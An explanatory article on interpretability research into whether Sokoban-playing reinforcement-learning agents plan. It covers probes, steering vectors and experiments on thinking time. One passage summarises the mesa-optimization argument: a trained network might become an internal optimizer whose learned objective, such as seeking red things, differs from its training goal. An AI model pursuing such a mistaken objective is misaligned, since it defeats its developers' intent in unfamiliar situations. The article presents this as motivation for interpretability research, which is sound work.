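# Probing Planning Agents for Plans, Targets and Subgoals

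## Planning agents, probes and the question they are meant to answer

A planning agent chooses what to do now by working out what could happen later. In a conventional chess program, the planning is written explicitly in the code, which tries out moves, follows their consequences and picks the line that ends best. It is harder to tell whether a neural network that has learned to play a game is planning. The network turns the board into a move through layers of arithmetic, and nothing in the code marks any of the numbers along the way as a future position or a place to reach. Researchers therefore record the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something about the agent's future from them, such as whether it will step on a certain square or in which direction it will next push a box. If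 the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about that future, but this doesn't by itself show that the agent is planning.

### Agents, rewards and world models

An agent, in this field, is a trained system that observes a situation and chooses actions step by step. Most of the game-playing agents learned by reinforcement learning. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into a probability for each possible action. Many agents also compute a value estimate, a forecast of the reward still to come. In the notation of Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, the quantity it forecasts is the return

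$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value estimate is the expected return if the agent carries on with its current policy. It concerns the future, but it is a single number, and a network could learn that boards of a certain look tend to end well without representing any of the moves that get there.

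A model-based agent has a world model, which predicts what state an action would lead to, and a planning algorithm that runs this model forward. AlphaZero, a board-game program, has the rules of the game built in, while its successor MuZero learns its model. Both use a handcrafted search procedure to plan. A model-free agent is designed without either part, but training could still produce something like them inside the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent without an explicit world model can learn to plan.

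### Sokoban

They studied this question in Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game from the early 1980s whose name means "warehouse keeper". In their version, the agent moves around an 8×8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets, which are marked squares that each need a box. At each step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. Moving into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box blocks it, in which case nothing moves. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level, and −0.01 at every step. The episode ends when all four boxes are on targets or after about 120 steps.

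Sokoban is hard because the agent cannot pull boxes. A box pushed into a corner stays there for good. A box against the outer wall can only slide along it, so the level is lost if there is no free target on that side, possibly long before the loss shows up in the reward. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target is risky for the same reason, because it earns a point immediately but may block the only corridor to the other targets. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) notes that Sokoban in its general form is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the puzzle.

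Early model-free agents did badly at Sokoban. Those in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) solved fewer than 60% of levels after a billion steps of training. Foresight still helps more recent agents. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes an agent trained on two-box puzzles to simulate its moves before making them. It solved 40% of four-box puzzles, although it saw the actual board only at every fifth move, while a planner that produced only actions solved 2%.

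### Extra thinking time and pacing

In 2019, Guez and colleagues showed that a model-free agent could outperform one with a world model. Their agent was a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, and it had no planning machinery. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of test levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and the imagination-augmented agent, which has a world model, solved 84% when they retrained it in their own set-up.

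They called their approach to planning "behaviourist", meaning that they looked at what the network could do rather than what went on inside it. A planner, they said, ought to cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from little data, and make good use of extra time to think. To test the last of these, they made trained networks do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board does not change during these steps, so the agent gets more computation but no new information. On levels of medium difficulty, its success rate rose by about 5%. A plain recurrent network without the grid-shaped internal state showed no such gain.

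Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the agent and found a similar pattern, with a gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps and a slight decline beyond sixteen. They also examined the source of the gain. On levels that the agent solved only with the six extra steps, those steps kept it from greedily putting its first box on a target about four steps too early.

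They also noticed that early in a level the agent sometimes walks in a small circle, touching no box, and returns to where it began. Their explanation is that the agent does this to get more computation before an irreversible push. It has no action for standing still, so it can only get that computation by walking somewhere harmless. One would expect training to have removed these detours, since each step carries a penalty (0.1 in their version), but a six-step detour loses only 0.6, compared with the 10 points for finishing.

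Several tests support this. Most of the circles start within the first five steps of a level, when the agent has had the least time to compute. Forcing it to compute for six steps before it moves removes about 75% of these early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent stand still for as many steps as a circle would have taken, it then followed its original path for at least 30 more steps in at least 60% of levels.

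In the most convincing test, Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the agent with an added do-nothing action. They kept the penalty for a move at 0.1 and set the penalty for doing nothing at various levels from 0.1 down to 0.05. As the penalty for doing nothing fell, the agent stood still more, while the total number of steps it spent in circles and pauses stayed roughly constant. Some circles are probably accidents, as Taufeeque and colleagues accept, but most look like a way to gain time for computation.

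None of this establishes what the network is computing. Running a recurrent network for longer in effect makes it deeper, and depth helps with many things besides planning. The extra rounds might carry information about a distant wall across the grid, or refine a rule of thumb about which box to leave until last, without the network representing any future action. Guez and colleagues recognised this difficulty, asking what to call a network that had learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly, and chose to judge by effects. But Bush and colleagues argued that the behaviour "only partially answers" the question, because other mechanisms could produce it in the environments studied, so going further required examining the network's internals.

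### Reading activations

The basic tool is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced for studying the layers of a network one at a time. Suppose the label, the thing the probe has to predict, is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square: up, down, left, right or never. The probe computes one score per class,

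$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of weights for class $k$, of the same length. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and predicts the class with the highest score. With two activations, $g = (2, -1)$, and weights of $(1, 0.5)$ for "left" and $(-0.5, 1)$ for "never", the scores are 1.5 and −2, so of these two the probe picks "left". To train it, researchers let the agent play many levels, record its activations, and take the labels from what the agent went on to do. Training adjusts only the probe's weights. The agent stays as it was.

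A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network and can find information encoded in more complicated ways. A bilinear probe falls between linear and nonlinear probes. It scores pairs of activation lists, which suits questions about two squares at once, such as where a piece will move from and to. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the disagreement among researchers over how powerful a probe should be. A complex probe gives a better estimate of how much information is present, but it may also compute things that the network never uses. A strong enough probe could, in principle, solve the Sokoban level on its own. To guard against this, researchers train a baseline probe of the same kind on the raw board or on an untrained network's activations, since a high score means little if the future can be predicted from the board alone.

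The score itself needs some care. In Sokoban the agent never pushes a box off most squares, so "never" is the right answer most of the time. If it is right for 80% of squares, a probe that always guesses "never" is 80% accurate and has learned nothing. Macro F1 exposes it. For each class, precision is the share of the probe's guesses of that class that are right, recall is the share of true cases that it finds, and F1 combines them as

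$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The lazy probe has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1 for "never", which gives an F1 of about 0.89, and its F1 is 0 for each of the four directions. Its macro F1, the plain average over the five classes, is therefore about 0.18. Real baselines can score close to this. When Bush and colleagues used a linear probe to predict, from the raw contents of a single square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, the probe's F1 was 0.90 for "never", 0.23 for "right" and 0 for the other three directions, which gives a macro F1 of about 0.23.

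Taufeeque and colleagues also used probes to test whether the agent paces in circles because its plan is not ready. If so, a probe for future box pushes should do poorly when a circle begins and improve quickly while it lasts. On hard levels, the probe's F1 was 51% at the start of circles and 68% at matching moments elsewhere. It then rose by 0.96 points per step inside circles, compared with 0.60 outside. The two distributions overlap a good deal, so this is a tendency that does not hold for every circle.

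### Changing activations

A probe finds a correlation between a network's activations and some property. Belinkov's main criticism of probing is that the probe and the network are trained separately, so successfully decoding a property does not show that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and watch what the agent does.

One way is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain with a language model in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting some chosen activations with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, those activations carry the difference between the two landmarks. With a game-playing network, the two inputs can be boards that differ in one piece. Copying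 activations from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. A component with a working backup will look unnecessary, because breaking it alone changes nothing. More generally, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that patching one site at a time can miss interactions between sites.

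The other way is steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the network runs. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) the vector is the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts, multiplied by a number that sets its strength. A linear probe supplies a vector ready-made. Adding $w_k$ to $g$ turns the score for class $k$ into

$$w_k \cdot (g + w_k) = l_k + w_k \cdot w_k$$

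which is always higher than before. The probe will therefore report the new class more strongly whatever the network does with the change. The evidence lies in the behaviour: add the vector for "left" at a box's square and see whether the agent pushes the box left.

### What a probe might have found

Suppose a box stands in the middle of a room, with one target to the north and another to the east. The target is where the box should end up. The route is the series of squares and directions it follows, and one target may have many routes. A plan is a represented sequence of possible future actions that influences the action the agent chooses now. A forecast of the same moves that had no effect on the choice would not be a plan. Look-ahead means using represented future moves, or their consequences, to choose the current move. Search also requires the agent to compare several sequences of moves,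 such as one leading north and one leading east, and select among them. An objective is the represented standard the agent uses to rank the outcomes.

Researchers define planning differently, so they may disagree about what a probe has found when it reads a future push from an agent's activations. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They call it causally represented if a simple model can read it from the network's state and changing that state changes the actions to match. They treat search as a separate question. An agent that held a single plan and revised it along the way, without comparing it with alternatives, could pass their test for a plan without doing any search.

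The last item on the list, the objective, drew in people who worry about learned goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. Behaviour cannot establish that a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the optimizing. Training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one it was trained on.

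Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and either goal would produce the same behaviour in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that seeks red things will navigate just as skilfully to the wrong place. If researchers could read the objective from the activations, they might catch the mistake beforehand, and Taufeeque and colleagues give this as a reason for studying the Sokoban agent. But the inference from plans to objectives is uncertain. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, and they add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

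## Reading box pushes and routes from a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues trained a Sokoban agent of the kind Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019 and used linear probes to look inside it for evidence that it forms and evaluates plans. To test whether the agent also acts on its plans, they steered it with vectors taken from the probes, and it often followed the route they had chosen.

### A network laid out like the board

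The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent layer with a running memory, called the cell state. At each update it keeps part of this memory, overwrites part and passes part on. In a ConvLSTM the memory is a grid and the updates are convolutions, which means that the layer updates each position using that position and its eight neighbours, with the same small set of weights everywhere. The grid here is 8×8, like the board, with 32 numbers, or channels, at each position, for a total of 2,048 per layer. The architecture makes it easy, though not necessary, for the agent to learn to use the numbers at each position to represent the corresponding square of the board. Bush and colleagues designed their probes on the assumption that it had learned to do so.

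The agent has three of these layers and runs all three in three passes, called ticks, for every move. The input marks each square of the board as one of seven kinds, such as a wall, a box or a box on a target. A convolutional encoder turns this input into a grid of numbers, which every layer receives at every tick. Each layer also passes information to the layer above, and the top layer's output goes back to the bottom layer at the next tick. A single convolution carries information only one square, so each layer also receives a summary of its own last output, computed over the whole board. After the third tick, the network produces a score for each of the five possible moves and a value estimate. The cell states then carry over to the next move.

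Researchers call this design DRC(3,3), for its three layers and three ticks. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps on 900,000 levels, and it then solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

### Two labels for every square

The probes predict two labels, and every square of the board has a value for each of them at every step.

The agent label for a square is "never" if the agent will not step onto the square again before the episode ends. Otherwise it is the direction of the agent's next step onto the square. The box label is "never" if the agent will not push a box off the square again, and otherwise it is the direction in which the next box will leave. Both labels have five classes: up, down, left, right and never. The paper describes the agent label inconsistently, sometimes as the side the agent comes from and sometimes as the direction it is moving. The example below uses the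 direction of movement, so "right" means that the agent enters the square moving right.

In a walled room of nine squares, the agent starts at A2, a box is at B2, and the target is C1. The shortest solution has four moves. The agent moves right onto B2, pushing the box to C2, then down to B3, right to C3, and up onto C2, pushing the box onto the target. Each cell of the table gives the agent label first and the box label second, with a dash for "never".

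| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – / – | – / – | – / – (target) |
| **2** | – / – (agent) | right / right (box) | up / up |
| **3** | – / – | down / – | right / – |

The box labels alone trace the box's route. They show a push right from B2, a push up from C2, and no push from C1, where the box stays. The two labels agree wherever a push takes place, since the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square. After the first move, both labels at B2 change to "never" because the agent does not return there.

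The labels depend on what the agent goes on to do. The level also has a six-move solution, in which the agent walks round underneath the box, pushes it up to B1 and then right. For an agent that preferred this solution, the box label would be "up" for B2 and "never" for C2, on the same board. The labels also don't record when moves happen. If the agent is going to cross a square twice, the label describes only the next crossing, and the table doesn't show which of the four moves comes first.

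### What the probes could read

Bush and colleagues trained the probes on about 107,000 board positions from 3,000 episodes played by the finished agent, and tested them on about 26,000 positions from another 1,000 episodes. They took the activations from the cell state after the third tick of each step and trained separate probes for each of the three layers.

The smaller probes receive only the 32 activations at the position that matches the square, so with five classes each has 160 weights. The larger probes receive the activations from the 3×3 patch of positions centred on the square, and each has 1,440 weights. Both are small for the amount of data, which limits how much of it they can memorise. The baseline probes receive the same single square or 3×3 patch from the raw board. The table gives macro F1, averaged over five training runs of each probe.

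| Label | Probe input | Raw board | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | one square | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent | 3×3 patch | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Box | one square | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box | 3×3 patch | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

32 of the agent's activations at a square are usually enough to predict which way a box will leave it, while the square's current contents are almost no help. The scores vary little between the three layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent holds a version of the same plan in each layer and refines it from one to the next.

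They also conclude that the agent stores this information square by square. If information about a square's future were spread over the activations of its neighbours, a probe given only the middle position would miss much of it and would improve a great deal when given the whole patch. The probes on the network gain between 0.01 and 0.08 from the larger patch, while the baseline roughly doubles its score because the surrounding walls and boxes help predict where a box can go. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since a probe that starts at 0.87 can't double its score. In the first layer, the larger patch removes around 40% of the agent label's shortfall from a perfect score, so the neighbours do hold some extra information. The one-square probe's strong performance is better evidence for local storage. Patches of 5×5 and 7×7 added little more.

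The network can store a result at one square after computing it from the whole board. By the third tick, the activations at a square can reflect distant walls and boxes that lie outside the baseline probe's input patch. The large gap between the two probes therefore shows that the network has combined information from beyond that patch. It doesn't show that this required planning, because a fixed rule applied to the whole board might predict many of the same pushes.

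Bush and colleagues also tried labels without directions, which recorded only whether the agent would visit a square or push a box off it. The scores rose only a little, so the activations do contain the directions. They also tried reversed labels, which recorded how the agent leaves a square and how a box arrives on one. One-square probes did somewhat worse on these, particularly for the agent. This makes sense because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto it.

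Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent represents its plan as a sequence of future actions. They trained probes on a layer's entire cell state, with 10,240 weights, to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. These probes beat the baseline by only a small margin. If the agent has a plan, it seems to represent that plan as a route on the board and work out the order of the moves as it goes. However, the result rules out only a list of timed actions that a linear probe could read.

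### How the decoded routes form

Running the one-square probe at all 64 positions produces a map of arrows. Bush and colleagues found that the arrows tend to form paths from particular boxes to particular targets, and that early in an episode they often form a complete solution. The map has mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route. The box routes have fewer mistakes than the agent's own path, and most errors in the agent's path occur where it walks without pushing a box. Bush and colleagues therefore suggested that the agent works out the box routes first and then fits its own steps around them.

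Redrawing the map after each tick or step shows how it develops. In some levels a line of arrows starts at a box and lengthens towards a target. In others it starts at a target and lengthens backwards until it meets a box or another line coming the other way. Several lines can grow within a single tick. Some routes appear and are later dropped. In one level the first decoded route took a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This route was short but impossible, because the box would have blocked the agent from squares it needed to reach to finish the push. It would also have cut off another box and target. Over the following ticks the map changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels the routes for two boxes at first led to the same target, and one of them later switched to a different target.

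Bush and colleagues think this resembles parallel bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two meet. That would suit Sokoban, since boxes and targets are obvious places to begin. But the evidence consists of pictures of five examples of each pattern, from levels built by hand to make plans easy to see. Bush and colleagues don't report how often the patterns occur in ordinary play, and they call this evidence qualitative. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* also calls it qualitative, and went on to look for the mechanism in the network's weights.

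The maps suggest that the agent searches, but they don't prove it. The squares at the two ends of a route are probably the easiest to label, because the box has to leave from where it stands and finish on a target. If the network settled those squares first, the arrows would seem to grow inwards from both ends even without search. A withdrawn route doesn't show that the agent compared two routes and chose the better one, because it may have held one route at a time and changed it when information about an obstacle arrived.

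Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and applied the one-square probes after every tick. The macro F1 rose over these ticks in all three layers, much as the probe scores of Taufeeque and colleagues rose while their agent paced in circles. The score measures how well the decoded map agrees with what the agent did afterwards, so it would rise in any network that gradually settles on a course of action, whether or not it searches. But the rise does rule out the idea that the agent works out all its future actions from the board in a single pass.

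A second experiment looked for evidence of search in the agent's behaviour. Bush and colleagues built levels in which a corridor has a target at its entrance, with a box next to the target and the agent next to the box. Another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target would seal the corridor, so the agent has to push it out of the way instead. If the agent works backwards from the far end, a longer corridor should take more thinking time. They made 80 levels for each corridor length and counted how many extra thinking steps the agent needed before it could solve at least half of them. It needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 extra steps for corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, respectively.

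So the agent needed about one more step, or three ticks, for every four squares of corridor. A network in which information spreads from square to square would show this pattern even if the information were only a warning that something lay at the end of the corridor. The decoded maps make the planning explanation more convincing. In five of the longest levels, the agent's decoded path at first led into the losing push. During the extra steps, a path extended from the end of the corridor back to the entrance, and then the first move changed. The agent solved all five levels with thinking time and none of them without it.

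Bush and colleagues also followed the agent through the first 50 million steps of training, fitting new probes after every million. Versions of the agent with higher probe scores also gained more from five steps of thinking time. The correlation was strong, but the scores and the gains could both have risen just because the agent was getting better at the game.

### Unfamiliar levels

A network that had memorised typical Sokoban futures should fail on boards unlike those it trained on. Bush and colleagues tried four kinds of such boards and again judged the results by eye, using five examples of each kind.

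The strangest levels had boxes and targets but no agent. Nothing can move on such a board, so the correct label for every square is "never". The probes nonetheless decoded routes that connected boxes to targets. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the activations hold only a forecast of what will happen, and it fits a process that starts from any boxes and targets on the board. In some of these levels the routes later disappeared, and Bush and colleagues could not explain why.

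Levels with five or six boxes instead of four gave similar results, with connected routes for the additional boxes. In another test, a new wall appeared after the first step and blocked the decoded route. The map changed to show a route around it in all five examples. When a wall disappeared instead, opening a shorter route, the map changed in only three of the five, and in the other two the agent kept to its longer route. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the agent treats some routes as finished and stops working on them. If so, it does not keep comparing its current route with every alternative, which would be reasonable in a game whose walls never move.

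### Other networks and another game

Many of these findings could be specific to the DRC(3,3), whose layout and repeated ticks suit a grid puzzle unusually well. Bush and colleagues therefore repeated the main steps in less depth on three other Sokoban agents.

Two of them were DRCs of different shapes, each trained for 100 million steps. The DRC(1,9) has one layer and nine ticks. It solved 84.9% of unseen levels and gained only 0.8% on medium levels from thinking time, but the probes found both labels at single positions. The DRC(9,1) has nine layers and one tick, which makes it much closer to an ordinary recurrent network. It solved 94.2% of unseen levels and gained 5.3% on medium levels from thinking time. The information appeared only in its upper layers, with the box label clear in layers 6 to 8 and the agent label clear in layers 8 and 9. In both agents, the decoded plan became more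 accurate with extra computation.

The third agent was a ResNet, a network that passes the board once through a stack of 24 blocks and has no memory from one step to the next. One-square probes for the box label improved up to about the tenth block and those for the agent label up to about the sixteenth, before both declined. This agrees with the suggestion that box routes come first and the agent's own path second. It also shows that gradual improvement does not require recurrence, since it can happen over successive blocks instead of successive ticks. The decoded box routes formed a working plan by the tenth block in only two of the four levels pictured. Steering worked in all three agents, to varying degrees.

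The evidence from a different game, Mini PacMan, is much weaker. The agent moves through a 13×13 maze eating food while ghosts chase it, and it can eat the ghosts for a short time after eating a power pill. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on this game and looked for the agent label, but found little sign of it. After some experimenting, they settled on a version of the label that covers only the next 16 steps. One-square probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in that time, but probes needed a 3×3 patch to predict the directions as well. Bush and colleagues were unsure whether the agent represents only the squares or the directions too.

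The decoded paths often ended at a pill or at a ghost the agent could eat, so their length varied with the situation. In a presentation of the work, Bush and colleagues called this "dynamic-horizon forward-facing" planning. If so, a fixed limit of 16 steps would only roughly match what the agent represents, which might explain the fairly low scores. They describe these results as very preliminary, and that caution is warranted because they chose the label after the first one had failed and did no steering to check it. A probe can only test for labels that researchers have already thought of, and their first guess for Sokoban may have been lucky.

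### AI agents repeat the investigation

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) provides some evidence on how hard that guess is. Du and Chung gave teams of AI agents the question Bush and colleagues had asked, the game and a trained agent to study, but withheld the paper and cut off web access. Their system, Station, has six language-model agents that choose their own lines of research, run experiments and publish papers for one another to read. Before any runs, Du and Chung split the original findings into 11 items: four on probing, four on how plans form and three on interventions.

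Over three runs, Station recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 items, or 76%. It found 99% of the probing items, but only 64% of those on plan formation and 60% of those on interventions. The agents did not discover that plans grow from both ends. Of all the claims, this one relied most on looking at pictures from levels designed for the purpose. Agents working mainly from probe scores could easily miss it, so their failure to find it is weak evidence against it.

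The study has limits as a replication, since Stephen Chung is an author of both papers. The original appeared in April 2025, and the models' training data ends between January 2025 and January 2026, so some of them may have been trained on the findings. Du and Chung respond that the models did not produce most of the findings when asked directly, and that an item counted only if the agents had experimental evidence for it. A language model graded the reports. But an author of the original paper also graded six of them, without knowing which system had written each, and agreed with the language model on 64 of 66 judgements.

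The comparison systems did far worse. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a main agent assigns tasks to others, recovered 6% of the findings, and versions of AI Scientist-v2, which follows a set research procedure, recovered 6% to 19%. Du and Chung concluded from the research records that these systems had chosen unsuitable labels early on, which held back their work on plans and interventions. The original study's failed search for timed actions shows how this can happen. A researcher who had tried only timed actions as labels would have found little above the baseline and could reasonably have concluded that the agent had no plan.

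## Changing the decoded plan in the Sokoban agent

A probe can decode a route from the network even if the route has no influence on what the agent does. The network has to estimate value as well as choose moves, and a forecast of the remaining steps would help with the estimate because each step slightly reduces the reward. If the network used the forecast only for that estimate and chose its moves some other way, the probe scores and the maps of arrows could look the same. To test whether the route influences the agent's moves, researchers can change it in the network and see whether the agent follows the new one.

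### Sending the agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues built levels that offer a short route and a long one. In Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can reach it by either route. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes stand next to targets and the fourth can reach its target by either route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers drew 25 levels of each type by hand, then rotated and reflected them to make 200. The rotations test the vectors for all four directions, but each type still has only 25 different puzzles.

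Bush and colleagues used the class weights of the one-square probes as steering vectors. In the agent levels, they added the "never" vector at every square of the short path and a direction vector at the first square of the long path. They added the "never" vectors at every step, but stopped adding the direction vector once the agent had stepped onto its square. In the box levels, they used the box label's vectors in the same way, with the direction vector at the box's starting square. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route.

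They changed one layer at a time and repeated each test with five separately trained probes. For comparison, they used vectors from five untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives the percentage of successes, with the standard deviation over the five sets of vectors.

| Layer | Agent route, probe vectors | Agent route, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
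|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The probe vectors rerouted the agent nearly always and the box in most levels. The agent still had to finish the puzzle, so the vectors didn't simply break the network. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the decoded map also changed to the long route. The map has to change at the edited squares, because the vectors come from the probe. But only the first square of the long route received a direction vector, so the network must have produced the rest of the arrows itself.

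### The trouble with the random vectors

The random vectors are a less reliable baseline than their averages suggest, because some of them had much of the same effect as the probe vectors. For agent routes in layer 1, success rates of 0, 0, 30, 60 and 80% for the five random sets would give about the mean and spread in the table. In layer 3, the spread is larger than the mean, which is possible only if at least one of the five sets sent the agent the long way in about 70% of levels or more.

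The agent has only two ways to reach the boxes, so any large enough disturbance to the activations along the short path, including one from a random vector, could push it onto the long one. Another of Bush and colleagues' tests adds to this worry. When they left out the "never" vectors and added only directions, success fell much further for agent routes than for box routes. They suggest that the agent chooses its own path largely by avoiding squares marked "never". That may be right, but the "never" vectors are added along the short path, where a random vector could also disrupt the agent, so disruption could account for part of the agent result.

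The probe vectors still did far better and much more consistently on average. The consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because five probes trained on the same data for the same label probably end up with nearly the same weights. The experiment therefore compares, in effect, one learned vector per class with five random ones. The clearest result is for box routes in layer 3, where the random vectors almost never worked. A better control would put a real probe vector with a different meaning on the short path, such as the one for the direction the agent was already going to walk. If the vector's meaning matters, the agent should stay on the short path.

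Bush and colleagues also varied the strength of the vectors. Weak vectors had little effect, and very strong ones also failed, probably because they pushed the activations outside the range that occurred in training. Adding directions at the second and third squares of the long route helped at low strengths but hurt at high ones.

Their tests on other Sokoban agents show that the best layer for reading a route is not always the best one for changing it. In the nine-layer DRC(9,1), box-route interventions worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probe was slightly more accurate in layer 8. In the ResNet, both kinds of intervention worked very well in the first block, where the probes were less accurate than in later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that the nine-layer agent represents its box routes in several layers but alters them in only one.

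### Winning levels the agent would lose

The shortcut interventions make the agent play worse. Bush and colleagues also tried to make it play better, using 200 levels similar to those in their thinking-time experiment. In these levels, the obvious first push seals off a corridor. The agent failed all 200 when it had to move immediately, but solved the vast majority when given thinking time.

They tried to replace the thinking time with a vector. One intervention added an agent direction at the corridor entrance, for a route that leads inside. Another added a box direction at the nearby box, to push it out of the way. They added the vector at every tick until the agent moved that box. With the right vector in the right layer, the agent won levels it otherwise lost. In layer 2, the agent direction worked very well, while the box direction did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the box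 direction worked much better than the agent direction.

The success of the agent direction is more interesting than that of the box direction, which comes close to determining the next push. The agent direction concerns a later step, so the agent still has to find a push that keeps the entrance clear. Changing a future part of the route changed the present move, as one would expect if the route is a plan. Bush and colleagues also suggest that the network checks for conflicts between plans in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, but this is a conjecture based on which interventions worked in which layers.

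### Plans and thinking time during training

Bush and colleagues saved 50 versions of the agent during its first 50 million steps of training. To measure how much each version gained from thinking time, they counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it failed normally but solved with five thinking steps. Versions with higher probe scores gained more, whichever layer the probe read. So did versions whose decoded routes improved more between the first and fifteenth ticks of thinking.

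The link with improving routes is closer to the claim that thinking time helps by improving the plan. But the link could still reflect the agent's general improvement, and the 50 versions are stages of a single agent, so they aren't 50 independent tests. An intervention avoids both problems by changing only the activations and keeping the network and the level the same.

The benefit from extra thinking time is an imperfect measure of planning. Taufeeque and colleagues trained an agent for two billion steps. Its benefit from thinking time on medium levels grew until about 200 million steps and then slowly declined, even though the agent kept getting better at those levels. They speculate that it had learned when to take extra time without being forced to. A correlation from the first 50 million steps may therefore not hold for the rest of training.

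### Interventions on ordinary levels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their probes on hard levels from the standard collection instead of levels drawn for the experiment. To see an effect there, they needed a more precise edit than adding a fixed vector. They made the smallest change that would raise the score of the chosen class to a set value $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

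Here $h$ is the list of activations and $p$ is the list of weights for the class. If $h = (2, -1)$ and $p = (1, 0.5)$, the score is 1.5. Raising it to 4 means adding $p$ twice, which gives $(4, 0)$. If the score is already above $\alpha$, nothing changes. The intervention also set the scores of the other classes to zero, so that the old direction would not interfere with the new one.

Taufeeque and colleagues made these edits at the current square of the box or agent and checked whether the agent's action changed to match. Box edits worked in 49.3% of cases and agent edits in 7.1%. Many of the box failures seemed to involve pushes that would have made the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall it would later have to leave. The researchers therefore added a best-case score, for which they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without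 causing an obvious deadlock. By this measure, the box probe scored 82.5% and the agent probe 20.7%. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later compared these figures with its own results from editing single channels.

Allowing three attempts makes the test generous, but other probes did badly on it. Taufeeque and colleagues had trained one probe to predict which box the agent would move next and another to predict which target it would fill next. Edits based on these probes had best-case scores of 15.1% and 13.2%, although they used values of $\alpha$ at least as high as the box edits did. The box probe is therefore unlikely to have succeeded just by disturbing the network.

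### Why the results for agent routes differ

A score of 20.7% seems inconsistent with the 90% or more that Bush and colleagues achieved for agent routes. Much of the gap probably comes from what the agent was doing when the researchers intervened. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that the activations for the agent's own movement affect its action only when it is not pushing a box. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent was walking towards the boxes, so those activations could affect its action. Taufeeque and colleagues did not limit their samples from hard levels to moments when the agent was walking.

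The measures of success also differ. Bush and colleagues changed several squares, reapplied the changes at every step, and gave the agent a choice between two routes that both solved the level. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the current square and checked whether the agent took a particular action, which could be pointless in that position.

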